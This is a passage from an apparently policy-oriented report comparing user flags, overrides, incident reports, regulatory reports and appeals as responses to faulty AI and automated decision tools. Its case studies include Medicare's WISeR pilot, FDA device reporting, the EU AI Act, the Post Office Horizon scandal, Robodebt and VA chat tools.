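| Joint Commission guidance | Health-care organisations that choose to | Monitoring tools in use, reporting problems to leaders and vendors, and confidential reporting of safety events to an outside body | No |

Measure 3.3 is the most useful of these for a team designing a channel, because it connects reports to the system's evaluation. An agency following it would have to count errors like the one Daniel flagged in his comment about the previous tenants when judging how well the risk tool works, not just file the comment. NIST does not prescribe a calculation, and nobody checks whether an organisation that cites the framework has done one.

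Daniel could use the first ISO provision to object that his agency relies too heavily on risk scores, and the second to report that the tool had harmed a family. An organisation can leave out either provision and still be certified if it justifies the omission in writing. A customer who wants to rely on an ISO certificate should therefore ask to see the list of provisions the organisation applied.

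Agencies have to follow M-25-21, but its feedback requirement is loose. It applies to high-impact AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency might comply with an annual survey and a public meeting, without putting a feedback button beside any output. Meeting the requirement also wouldn't necessarily solve the problem at the Department of Veterans Affairs, where the patient-safety centre had little contact with the teams behind the chat tools.

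For hospitals, the Joint Commission's guidance comes closest to covering a flag's whole path from nurse to vendor. The guidance is voluntary and does not affect accreditation, but a hospital could cite it in negotiations because a vendor will find it harder to dismiss a request that the hospital's accreditor recommends.

### Should the law require a channel?

Recent debate in the United States has focused on the disclosure duties that HTI-5 removes, but much of it also applies to feedback. In 2023, ONC wanted feedback on every kind of decision-support tool, but by late 2025 it was arguing that its disclosure and risk-management rules burdened developers without helping patients.

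ONC's main argument for the proposed cuts was that the information seemed to go unused. It said it had no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened, recorded or changed any of the required facts. It had predicted savings of up to $3 billion over ten years from hospitals choosing better sepsis models, but it found no research suggesting that this was happening.

That evidence is weak, because the duties had been in force for less than a year and hospitals had no reason to publish how often their staff opened a disclosure page. ONC had also required access only for "a limited set of identified users", so the rule did not guarantee that a ward nurse could see the information. According to Nonalgorithmic, most commenters on the proposal opposed removing the disclosures, and some pointed out that the real readers were hospitals' governance, purchasing and safety teams.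 Those teams would also be the natural readers of a feedback export.

Developers object to the cost and to unequal treatment. The EHR Association (2026), which represents makers of record software, welcomed HTI-5 in general terms and was pleased that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations. It had earlier complained that the disclosure and risk-management duties applied to certified record software but not to similar tools sold by many other companies. The complaint is fair, but ONC could also have answered it by seeking rules for those companies, if Congress had given it the authority.

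The US government estimates that HTI-5 will save $1.55 billion. That figure covers all the criteria HTI-5 removes or revises, most of which have nothing to do with AI, so it can't be used to estimate the cost of a feedback function. A text box and an export of six fields should cost far less to maintain than 31 facts about every model.

A feedback link can be valuable even when people hardly ever use it, because one comment can be enough to repair an alert for a whole hospital. Comments sent through one of the links that Rubins and colleagues studied led to the four-hour repair of the antidepressant alert. Those links would still look like a failure by ONC's test for disclosures, which was whether clinicians used them. That test fits disclosures better because a disclosure has no effect if nobody reads it.

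Nonalgorithmic gives another argument for requiring records. Its example is Medicare's trial of AI-assisted prior authorisation, in which companies review treatment requests before Medicare agrees to pay. In Texas, the AI approved 62 per cent of requests and clinicians' reviews raised the total to 84 per cent, so the reviewers approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. These were not necessarily all AI errors, because a system can properly send uncertain requests to a person. The public knows how often human review changed the result only because the government kept records and a campaign group, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, sued to obtain them.

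The more serious objection to a mandate is that it could produce feedback boxes that nobody reads, which HTI-1 allowed. Hospital staff already give the lack of replies as a reason for not reporting incidents, so they might conclude that flagging is pointless if nobody answers a compulsory box. A law could instead require a named reviewer and a reply to each written comment. That would have meant about two replies a day for the feedback link at Mass General Brigham.

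## How does a flag differ from an appeal, an incident report or another formal review?

If a law guaranteed every flag a named reviewer and a reply, flags would become more like formal reviews. But they would still lack someone who can change the decision and a deadline for that person to decide, both of which an appeal usually has. An appeal also demands much more of the person who starts it, and end users usually can't file one.

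This table compares five responses to a doubtful output. Hospitals and agencies mostly write their own rules for internal incident reports, so that column describes common practice.

| | Flag | Override | Internal incident report | Mandatory report to a regulator | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may start it | Any end user with access to the channel | The user making the decision, sometimes with a senior colleague's approval | Usually any member of staff | The company or organisation that the law names | The affected person, or somebody acting for them |
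| What it costs them | A click or a sentence | A click, perhaps a written reason, and possible blame if the user is wrong | A longer form, and sometimes fear of blame | An investigation and paperwork | Forms, evidence and waiting, and sometimes the price of the treatment |
| Who decides | Whoever maintains the tool, if anyone reads the flag | The user | The safety team and managers | The regulator, mostly on the manufacturer's evidence | An official with authority over the decision |
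| How independent that person is | Seldom independent of the tool's owner | Free to disagree with the tool, unless managers penalise it | In the same organisation, but often in another department | Independent of the hospital and the manufacturer | Anyone from a colleague of the first decision-maker to a judge |
| Is an answer owed? | No | No | Depends on local policy | Not to the nurse or patient who noticed the fault | Yes |
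| Deadline | None | None; it takes effect at once | Depends on local policy | 5 to 30 days for US device reports; 2 to 15 days under the EU AI Act | 60 days at the first level in Medicare |
| Power to change the decision | None | Yes, in this case | None | None, but the regulator can act against the product | Yes, in this case |
| Record left | A message in the tool's files | An entry in the patient's or client's record | A file in the safety system | A report held by the regulator, which the US publishes in part | A written decision |

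An end user often has evidence that would help the affected person appeal. Daniel, the child-welfare worker, can flag the family's risk score for counting neglect reports about the previous tenants, but he normally can't appeal, because the decision isn't about him. The family may be able to challenge what the agency does next, but they may not know that the score exists. Their challenge would be much stronger if the file that the appeal officer reads included Daniel's flag.

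An appeal can also succeed without fixing the software. The officer might end the investigation of this family without asking why the tool matched people by address. A flag is more likely to prompt that question, but it can't stop an investigation that has already begun.

The people who maintain an alert know its rule and can sometimes fix it within hours, but when they review a flag they are judging their own work. An appeal officer is more independent and has less reason to defend the tool, but may see only the score, without the data or model version behind it.

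The duty to answer matters most when the organisation disagrees with the person complaining. A team can leave an unwelcome flag unanswered, but an official who rejects an appeal must say so, usually with reasons, and the person can often challenge those reasons at a higher level.

### Device reports in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices. Much decision-support software doesn't legally count as a device, so its faults may never enter this system. For software that does, federal rules set these terms:

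- A manufacturer has 30 days to report a death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to. The same deadline applies to a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again.
- A manufacturer has five working days if the event requires action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public.
- A hospital has ten working days. It must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. It doesn't have to report malfunctions that hurt nobody.
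- Individual doctors, nurses and patients may report, but have no duty to.

These rules leave a gap for near misses. Suppose an AI device recommends ten times the right dose and a nurse catches the error. The hospital has no duty to report it, because the patient is unharmed. The manufacturer must report it if the same malfunction could easily kill the next patient, but it may only find out through the nurse's flag. The 30 days start when any of the manufacturer's employees learns of the event, so they can start when a support agent reads the flag, even if the agent doesn't realise it.

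Manufacturers file nearly all US device reports. Hospitals account for about 0.5 per cent and voluntary reporters for about 0.7 per cent, according to figures cited in *National adverse event reporting for medical devices in Israel, 2013–2024*. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* gives several reasons for under-reporting: staff don't connect the event with the device, don't know how to report it, or work in places where reporting is uncommon.

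The reports that do arrive often don't show whether AI was at fault. In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024) reviewed 429 reports about devices that use AI and judged 108 (25 per cent) potentially related to the AI. Another 148 (34 per cent) had too little information to tell. The share potentially related to the AI could therefore be anywhere from 25 to 60 per cent, depending on the unclear reports.

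*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) measured how much basic information was missing from 943 reports filed from 2010 to 2023 about AI devices. It counted a field as missing if it was blank or contained only "No information".

| Missing information | Reports on AI devices | Device reports in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100 per cent | 90 per cent |
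| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73 per cent | 43 per cent |
| When the event happened | 32 per cent | 22 per cent |
| The reporter's occupation | 30 per cent | 13 per cent |

The 73 per cent figure may be too high, because Babic and colleagues' own counts for that field give 65 per cent. Either figure is well above the one for devices in general. Location and date matter for AI because a model can work well in one hospital and badly in another, or get worse as the patients change.

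The categories don't fit AI faults well either. A report must describe a malfunction, an injury or a death, but a model that performs worse for one ethnic group may be working as its maker built it. The international coding scheme used in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* puts ordinary software faults and AI faults under the same top-level heading. The reported deaths are also misleading. Babic and colleagues found two among the 943 reports, both involving users of a blood-glucose app. One family said the death was unrelated to the device, and nothing in the other case indicated that the device was involved.

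Nobody can calculate a rate of AI harm from this database. More than 98 per cent of the reports that Babic and colleagues studied concerned fewer than five devices, possibly because those manufacturers were unusually conscientious about reporting. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that only 5.2 per cent of the AI devices cleared up to July 2023 had any reported adverse events, but the other devices may be safe or their users may not have reported problems.

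Near misses make up much of what users could flag, but they are especially rare in reports. *From model failure to system harm* summarises 266 reports on machine-learning devices, of which 4 per cent described near misses and 16 per cent described harm. A hospital that wants to learn from near misses will have to collect reports of them itself.

### Formal routes in Europe

The EU AI Act creates a duty to report serious incidents, a right to complain and a right to an explanation. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) adds a right to human review of some automated decisions.

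| Route | Who can or must use it | What others must then do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | The developer of a high-risk system must report serious incidents | The developer investigates and corrects the fault; the regulator takes appropriate measures within seven days | 15 days in general; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
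| AI Act, Article 85 | Anyone with grounds to think that somebody has broken the Act | The regulator takes the complaint into account in its supervision | None |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A person whom a decision based on certain high-risk systems significantly affects, in a way they consider harmful | The deployer explains the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | None stated |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A person subject to a significant decision made solely by automated means | In many cases, the organisation has a human reconsider the decision and lets the person contest it | One month to respond, extendable by two |

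Serious incidents under Article 73 include death, serious harm to health, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The developer must report an incident as soon as it establishes a link with the AI system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than the time limits in the table. It can send an incomplete report first and add the rest later. Until the developer has told the regulator, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect the search for causes. This rule could conflict with a hospital's wish for a quick repair, so the hospital should save the faulty version and its logs before anyone changes the system.

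An agency or hospital that deploys the AI and identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the developer, and then the regulator. For AI in medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, because European device law has its own rules for reporting deaths and injuries.

Suppose a European agency stops a woman's housing benefit after a high-risk system wrongly counts a previous tenant's income as hers and scores her as ineligible. Under Article 86, she can ask the agency how the system influenced the decision. The explanation may reveal the error, but it doesn't restore her benefit, so she still has to appeal under national law. She or her caseworker can also complain to the regulator under Article 85. The regulator might then inspect the system, but Article 85 doesn't require it to decide her case or tell her what it found.

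A woman's caseworker could flag her score and get her recorded income corrected that afternoon. But if the agency ignored the flag, the caseworker would have no right to a decision, whereas if the woman appealed, somebody would have to make one.

The right to human review under Article 22 applies only when a decision rests solely on automated processing, and with decision-support AI a person is supposed to decide. Whether the right applies depends on what that person does in practice. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, that producing a score can be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. An agency whose caseworkers almost never override a score could face the same argument, and either side could use its record of overrides as evidence.

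Even then, the person's rights depend on the legal basis for the decision. If it rests on a contract or the person's consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the result. If a national law authorises the automated decision, as is more likely for public benefits, that law must provide suitable safeguards, which vary by country.

Articles 73 and 86 cover only high-risk systems, so they will probably have little practical effect until the postponed rules for those systems start to apply in December 2027. Article 22 has applied since 2018.

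### WISeR: what a compulsory second look can do

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, launched its trial of AI-assisted prior authorisation, called WISeR, in six states in January 2026. Doctors there must ask for approval before certain treatments, such as knee arthroscopy for arthritis, or have Medicare check the claim before it pays. Six technology companies review the requests with the help of AI and earn a share of the savings when they turn a request down. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* and guidance from the companies and doctors' groups describe this path:

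1. The doctor sends a request to the company, which typically has three days to decide, or two if a delay could endanger the patient.
2. If the software doesn't approve the request, it goes to a clinician. Only a clinician can refuse it.
3. After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as necessary, and can ask to discuss it with another clinician.
4. The doctor can also go ahead without approval and send Medicare the bill, after warning the patient in writing that Medicare may not pay.
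5. If Medicare denies that claim, the doctor or patient can appeal.

The clinicians in steps 2 and 3 work for the company that earns money from refusals. The appeal is more independent. In Texas, Cohere Health is the review company, but Novitas, one of Medicare's regular claims contractors, handles appeals, according to the Texas Medical Association's *WISeR's Texas Administrators Coordinate with TMA to Ease Transition*. However, patients can appeal only after having the treatment and receiving a denied claim, according to Cohere Health's help pages, so those who can't risk the bill, or whose doctors won't operate without approval, can't appeal.

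In Texas, human clinical review reportedly raised the approval rate from 62 per cent to 84. If both figures cover the same requests, the share of non-approvals that the review reversed is

(84 − 62) / (100 − 62) = 22 / 38 = 58 per cent

The Washington Post reported these figures in March 2026, before the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) filed its lawsuit. EFF's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violation of the Freedom of Information Act* (2026), filed on 25 March, cites the Post's article, and accounts of the lawsuit often repeat the figures. The records that EFF released in October include letters from CMS to four of the six companies, but not to Cohere Health.

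The reports also leave some doubt about what clinicians reversed. According to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*, 62 per cent of requests were approved "on the first submission", and the rate rose to 84 per cent after physician review at Cohere Health. The software may have approved 62 per cent and clinicians another 22 on the same paperwork, in which case the review led to approval for many requests without any effort from patients. Or some doctors may have had to resubmit with more documents, so the rise would partly reflect their persistence. Cohere Health's chief medical officer expects approval rates to improve as doctors get used to the documentation, which suggests that missing paperwork explains at least some of the gap.

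The 58 per cent figure shows how much would go wrong if somebody removed the clinician and treated every non-approval as a refusal. On either reading, it is not the AI's error rate, because a cautious system will send clinicians many requests that deserve approval.

### Why a built-in review reaches more people

A built-in review starts automatically, whereas an appeal requires the patient to know that software was involved, suspect an error and find the right form, or at least to have a doctor willing to pursue it.

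Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of Medicare, illustrates the difference. According to Becker's Payer Issues' *31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot*, a group of lawmakers cited a 2018 inspector-general report in which 75 per cent of appealed denials were overturned. Only about 1 per cent of denials were appealed. Appeals have since become more common. Recent counts by KFF, a health-policy research group, indicate that patients and doctors appeal about one in nine refusals of prior authorisation, and that insurers reverse more than four in five of the refusals appealed.

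In Texas, 380 of 1,000 requests were not approved at first. If there had been no clinical review and people had contested one in nine, as in Medicare Advantage, there would have been about 42 appeals, and about 34 patients would have won. The reported figures imply that clinical review led to approval for 220. The comparison is rough because the Medicare Advantage refusals had often already been through some human review. People who appeal also probably have stronger cases than those who don't, so the success rate of appeals doesn't show that four in five of the unappealed refusals were wrong.

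This protection has limits. WISeR's clinicians must review refusals, but an unsafe treatment that the software approves gets no second look unless an audit includes it. The review also depends on the clinician's attention. OPB's *Washington seniors face denied, delayed care under AI Medicare review program* (2026) reports that some doctors in Washington State doubt that trained clinicians are really reviewing the refusals. The doctors can't check whether they are right because they can't see the reviewer's work.

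### What CMS promises and what the records show

CMS argues that WISeR doesn't change what Medicare covers and that human clinicians make every refusal. It also points to financial safeguards. A company receives at most one payment per patient for a given service, however often the doctor resubmits the request, and it bears the cost of each review. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, it gets no payment for a refusal that is later overturned on resubmission or appeal. CMS audits decisions and can reduce payments to a company that is often inaccurate, or expel it. CMS expected approval rates to differ at first from those in Medicare Advantage, and it deliberately chose services for the pilot that it considers prone to waste.

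These are serious safeguards, but some of them work only if the doctor or patient acts. A company keeps its payment for a wrong refusal if nobody resubmits or appeals and no audit finds it. According to records EFF obtained, low quality scores reduce payments by only 5 to 10 per cent. The same records show that two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. The refusals may have been right, but their number and Virtix's high refusal rate are good reasons to audit them.

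The October release contained more than 800 new pages, according to Cohen and Guariglia (2026) in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment*. Letters in it show that a formal deadline doesn't guarantee a decision, and without one a doctor has nothing to resubmit or discuss. In February, CMS told the New Jersey company, Genzeon, that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. It told the Arizona company, Zyter, that neither doctors nor patients had received any decision letters, according to Hanson in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*.

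Genzeon accepted full responsibility and said it had resolved most of the causes. Zyter blamed technical problems during a short launch period and said the problems had not affected clinical review. The letters cover only the first three months and don't show whether any patient lost treatment that Medicare should have covered.

Delay can harm a patient even when treatment is eventually approved. A report from Senator Cantwell's office describes a Washington man named Edgerly, whose back pain kept him from driving or leaving the house. WISeR denied him an epidural injection on 4 March and approved it on 30 March, more than seven weeks after the first request. He had tried to pay for it himself, but the provider refused while it was contesting the decision. After the injection he could walk again. The report calls the provider's challenge an appeal, although under WISeR's rules it was presumably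 a resubmission.

Informal complaints also had some effect. When CMS wrote to Virtix in March about blank decision letters and questionable patterns of refusals, it said it had received multiple complaints from providers. No single complaint obliged CMS to act, but together they helped start a process in which Virtix had to respond, and CMS later required it to submit a corrective plan. In Ohio, doctors used a feedback form to describe patients in pain who had waited weeks for a decision, but they could not use the form to get those patients' requests decided.

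### When a flag should become a formal report

Hospitals and agencies can ignore a flag, whereas an appeal or a mandatory report comes with duties. But a flag is so easy to send that somebody may report a fault before it hurts anyone. A formal review often starts only after a refusal or an injury, and many people never start one. An organisation can combine the two by deciding in advance which flags its staff must escalate to formal review.

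The triggers below are suggestions. The legal deadlines mentioned in the table are real, but no study has tested the others.

| What the user or reviewer knows | What to start | When |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody died or suffered serious harm, and the output may have contributed | An internal incident report, and a check on whether the law requires a report to the manufacturer or regulator | The same day; a US hospital has ten working days for a device report |
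| Nobody was hurt, but the same fault could kill or seriously injure the next person | An internal incident report, and a written notice to the developer if its product may be at fault | The same day |
| A decision based on a doubtful output is about to take effect, and the user can't change it | A call to somebody who can, and advice to the affected person about any right of appeal | Before the decision takes effect |
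| The output may have broken data-protection or discrimination law | A referral to the legal or data-protection team, which in the EU should also consider Article 73 | By the next working day |
| The same serious fault returns after the team has announced a repair | An internal incident report that mentions the earlier flag | By the next working day |
| A flag about possible serious harm has had no answer | A referral to the safety office or a senior manager | After one working day |
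| The tool's owner rejects a flag about serious harm, and the user still disagrees | A review by somebody outside the owner's team | Within a week |

Ruth's flag about the dialysis patient meets the second trigger. If the hospital wrote the fluid protocol itself, the internal report matters most. Daniel's flag meets the third trigger if the agency is about to visit the family. It may also meet the fourth, because the file attributes other people's history to the family. The radiologist's complaint about an irrelevant medication reminder meets none of the triggers and can stay with the alert team.

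A suspicion should be enough to escalate a flag, since even specialists who read FDA reports often can't tell whether AI was at fault. Waiting for proof would also use up the time allowed for a mandatory report. A US hospital has ten working days, starting when its medical staff have information that reasonably suggests a reportable event, which may be well before the safety office opens the flag.

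The triggers require serious harm, a serious risk or an effect on somebody's rights, which limits how many reports the low thresholds send to the safety office. The triage team can do the extra paperwork, so the user still writes only one sentence. If nurses had to fill in a long form every time they used the word "unsafe", some would probably choose a milder word.

Whoever escalates the flag should attach the original message and preserve the evidence immediately. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) proposes a list of facts for hospital reviews of AI failures, modelled on the meetings at which doctors examine deaths and complications. The list includes the tool's approved and actual uses, its version and settings at the time, the source of the data, and whether logs are available. If the flag captured the output and version automatically, the investigator already has some of these facts.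 The list also includes whether existing monitoring should have detected the event, which the investigator will have to work out from the system's records.

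## Who is answerable when a flag is ignored?

After an AI failure, an investigator will also ask whether anyone had already reported the fault. If a hospital was warned about it in March, the hospital will struggle to argue that an injury it caused in April was unforeseeable.

In law, an organisation broadly has "actual notice" of a danger it knows about and "constructive notice" of one it should have known about. The rules vary between countries and types of claim, but either kind can count against an organisation that failed to act. A flag is good evidence of notice because it has a date and describes the fault. If nobody opened it, managers can truthfully say they didn't know, but a court may still decide that a hospital that invites safety reports should have read them.

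Suppose Ruth flags the order for fluids on Monday. On Friday, a nurse who has never heard of the problem gives fluids to another dialysis patient, who then struggles to breathe. The hospital had four days to warn its wards. Ruth's flag moves responsibility towards the hospital and away from the second nurse, who had no particular reason to doubt the protocol.

Ruth's own position depends on what she did after noticing the danger.

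| What Ruth did | How the record helps her | How it could hurt her |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged the alert and refused to give fluids | It shows her reason at the time | If the patient needed fluids, it shows that the delay was her choice |
| Flagged the alert and gave the fluids | It shows that she warned the hospital | It shows that she foresaw the harm and went ahead |
| Gave the fluids and said nothing | Nothing suggests that she saw the danger | Nothing supports her if she later says she objected |

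A nurse who doubts an order but feels unable to refuse it may therefore be safer keeping quiet, when the hospital should want her to speak up. A feedback form could reduce this risk with a box for "I followed this output because I had no authority to override it". The record would then show both her concern and why she went ahead.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the blame for an automated system's failure can fall on a person who had little control over what the system did. It draws on several well-known accidents involving automated systems and the media coverage of them. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator", in the words of EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography.

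The idea fits Ruth well if hospital rules required her to follow the protocol and no doctor was available to approve an exception. It fits badly if a doctor suspects that the dose in a drafted note is wrong, flags the draft and signs it anyway, despite being free to change it. That doctor had plenty of control, though the hospital and developer may share the blame. Many cases fall in between. A caseworker may be formally free to reject a risk score but have a manager who penalises rejections, which leaves the caseworker with less control in practice than under the formal rules.

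A flag can protect someone from becoming a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for the failure of a system they had little control over, because it shows that they tried to get the system fixed. But the organisation can also quote the flag against them.

### Horizon: a helpline that turned doubts into debts

Two public scandals show what can happen to warnings over many years. They involved Horizon, the UK Post Office's accounting software, and Robodebt, an Australian scheme that calculated welfare debts by averaging people's income. Neither system was AI in today's sense.

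In 1999, the Post Office began installing Horizon, a system that recorded each branch's transactions and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should have. The sub-postmasters who ran the branches had to complete a statement at the end of each trading period before they could start the next. If a branch had less cash than Horizon calculated, the sub-postmaster had to pay the difference, either at once or out of future income. Bugs sometimes made Horizon show shortfalls that did not exist. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that sub-postmasters began complaining almost as soon as the system was in use.

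Horizon had no function for disputing a figure, so sub-postmasters had to ring a helpline. In *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (2021), the Court of Appeal accepted an earlier finding that the Post Office treated shortfalls as undisputed debts even when sub-postmasters had called to challenge them. At most, the Post Office might give them a year to pay.

Some sub-postmasters borrowed money to cover shortfalls they did not believe were real. Others could not pay and signed statements saying the missing cash was there. The Post Office, which brought its own prosecutions, then charged people with false accounting and used their signatures as evidence against them, though they had doubted the output when they signed.

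Some of the calls did reach people who understood the software. Investigators at Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon, opened a technical report called a PEAK when the helpline referred a problem to them, and these reports fed into a Known Error Log. One PEAK from April 2001 recorded complaints from several branches about "phantom sales" that nobody had made. Royal Mail engineers had watched them appear at one branch, but Fujitsu still blamed the operators. The High Court later called that conclusion "simply and entirely unsupportable".

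By 2010, the Post Office was worried about the consequences of admitting faults. A note discussed at a meeting of Post Office and Fujitsu staff described a bug affecting about 40 branches, none of which had been informed. One risk it listed was that news of the bug could give branches "ammunition to blame Horizon for future discrepancies". In August that year, Rod Ismay, a senior manager, considered an independent review and warned that the Post Office would have to disclose any investigation in court. The Post Office did not commission such a review until July 2012.

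In July 2013 another sub-postmaster reported a "phantom cheque". A senior official replied that the Post Office could not investigate the claim without more details and Fujitsu's help, and added that staff already had "enough on" with such requests.

The same month, Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, told it to collect all reports of Horizon defects in one place, so that prosecutors could find and disclose them. Staff began a weekly conference call. After the third call, Clarke heard that someone had ordered minutes from an earlier one to be destroyed. He warned in writing that deliberately avoiding the duty to keep records could amount to a conspiracy to pervert the course of justice.

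### Getting hold of the error log

The log became central when about 550 sub-postmasters sued. In 2017, the Post Office resisted handing it over, arguing that it belonged to Fujitsu and covered only minor problems. Its barrister gave the example of a printer that needed a kick. These descriptions came from Fujitsu, and *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (Fraser, 2019), the High Court's decision on the software, found them wrong. The Post Office's contract with Fujitsu plainly gave it a right to the log.

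The Post Office's barrister had suggested a compromise that let both sides' experts inspect the log, and they found many of the bugs there. The Post Office's own expert called its entries "a rich source of evidence". The judge found that 22 bugs had caused lasting errors in branch accounts. About 5,000 more entries emerged only in October 2019, after the trial had ended, because Fujitsu had wrongly said it no longer held old versions.

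The log was still incomplete, because Fujitsu did not always create an entry for a known error, and one entry could cover many PEAKs. Someone who read only the log might think a fault had occurred once when it had affected many branches. A hospital that merges duplicate flags into one ticket should therefore record how many reports it received and which wards sent them.

As far as the Court of Appeal knew, the Post Office had not disclosed the log or the PEAKs in any of the 42 prosecutions the court reviewed. The Post Office charged one defendant, Josephine Hamilton, with theft, although its own investigator had found no evidence of it. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charge if Hamilton admitted false accounting and repaid £36,644. They would not accept a plea that blamed the computer.

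Guildhall Chambers (2024), a group of barristers, estimates that the Post Office prosecuted 736 people between 2000 and 2014. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of the 42 convictions under appeal, ruling that fair trials had been impossible and that the prosecutions were an affront to the public conscience. When the inquiry published its first volume in July 2025, about 10,000 people were eligible claimants in the compensation schemes.

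Sub-postmasters are an unusually severe example of Elish's crumple zone. They had almost no control over Horizon, yet they took the blame and the financial and criminal consequences. Deciding who in the organisations should answer for this has taken much longer. The inquiry found that senior and junior Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original system could produce false data, yet the Post Office "maintained the fiction" that it was always accurate. The inquiry left the detailed evidence on who knew what to later volumes, which were still unfinished in July 2026, according to BTW Media. It has no power to determine civil or criminal liability.

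Fujitsu and the Post Office shared responsibility for the sub-postmasters' flags, but their work conflicted. Fujitsu looked for bugs while the Post Office collected the debts, even when questions about the software were still open. Neither had a deadline for settling the matter. Suspending each disputed debt until somebody had checked the transaction data would have given the Post Office a strong reason to investigate quickly.

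Outsiders were also questioning Horizon by 2009, when two Members of Parliament wrote to the government and Computer Weekly published an article. They could not see the error log, and the Post Office kept insisting that Horizon was sound. Among outsiders, experts with access to the records did the most to establish the facts.

### Robodebt: "working as intended"

From 2015, Australia's government compared the income that welfare recipients had reported with averages calculated from their annual tax data. It then left recipients to prove that any resulting debt was wrong, as The Canberra Times describes.

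Averaging fails when income is uneven. Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and truthfully reports no income while on benefits. Averaged over 26 fortnights, her pay is A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she earned nothing.

In 2014, before the robodebt scheme began, Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the department that ran it, had reservations about putting the policy forward without testing, according to *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023).

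Staff who handled the debts later raised more concerns. Luke Baker, a review officer until 2017, told the royal commission that there was "no rationale" for how the debts arose. Previously, the debt team had supplied an explanation. Bannister reports in *'Bizarre' debt notices flagged by Centrelink employees* that employees who raised concerns heard "over and over" that the system was working as intended. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned that the government was "stealing" from vulnerable people, and retired in 2017 after nobody acted. One anonymous former employee, quoted by Riotact (2023), said that managers very strongly advised staff not to raise concerns.

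The managers' answer may have been true, since the software was averaging income as its designers intended. But the design was at fault, and some of the staff were objecting to it, so the answer did not address their concerns.

The Robodebt scheme ended in 2020, after the Federal Court found it unlawful in late 2019. The Albanese Government's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a statement from the previous government's political opponents, reports more than 500,000 victims.

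Officials did have to answer for some of the ignored warnings. The New Daily (2024) reports that Australia's public service commissioner found that Kathryn Campbell, who had led the department, breached the code of conduct 12 times, including by responding inadequately to whistleblower complaints and creating a culture that prevented scrutiny. The commissioner also found that Campbell had resumed income averaging in August 2017 when she "knew, or ought to have known" that the debts might be inaccurate. This closely resembles the inquiry's finding about Horizon, and in both cases earlier complaints make "ought to have known" much easier to prove.

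The findings came about seven years after the resumption. According to the Australian Public Service Commission, the royal commission had referred only people who could still be sanctioned if found in breach, which in practice meant current employees. It recommended changing the law to make clear that the commissioner could investigate former agency heads as well, the Goulburn Post reports.

Robodebt fits the idea of a moral crumple zone less well than Horizon does. The operators closest to the system were the agency's staff, and some suffered for speaking up or left their jobs. But the scheme's errors mostly harmed welfare recipients, who did not operate the system. An organisation that makes the affected person prove the software wrong can protect a faulty system without blaming its own staff.

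### What inspectors found at Veterans Affairs

The VA has not had a comparable scandal with its AI chat tools, and its inspectors did not list any injured patients. In January 2026, the VA Office of Inspector General warned in its *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* that the department's health service had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. Without one, the health service could not tell the people running the tools about problems or detect patterns in those problems.

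The inspectors' full report in June described how this happened. The VA treats a separate tool that listens to visits and drafts notes as "high-impact", a federal category that requires testing, monitoring and feedback from users. It did not put the chat tools in this category, although staff also use them to draft notes. VA leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and emphasised the user's responsibility. One said the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level".

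That approach could easily create a moral crumple zone. A clinician who pastes in a transcript is responsible for checking the draft, but can't test the model on thousands of notes or find out whether colleagues have seen the same error. The VA Office of Inspector General also rejected the comparison with a search engine, because a chat tool writes new text instead of pointing to existing pages.

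The inspectors made three recommendations, and the department agreed with two of them and agreed in principle with the other:

| Recommendation | The department's response | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Define which clinical uses are allowed, who oversees them and how to reduce the risks | Agreed in principle | Write guidance on quality checks, staff responsibilities and penalties for inappropriate use |
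| Consider applying the note-drafting tool's safeguards to the chat tools | Agreed | Write guidance on testing, monitoring and user support |
| Add AI risks to existing patient-safety programmes and train staff to report them | Agreed | Update the reporting systems and develop training materials |

The target date for all three is April 2027. The department has already added a patient-safety representative to a committee that assesses AI and included safety information in the support materials for upcoming AI products.

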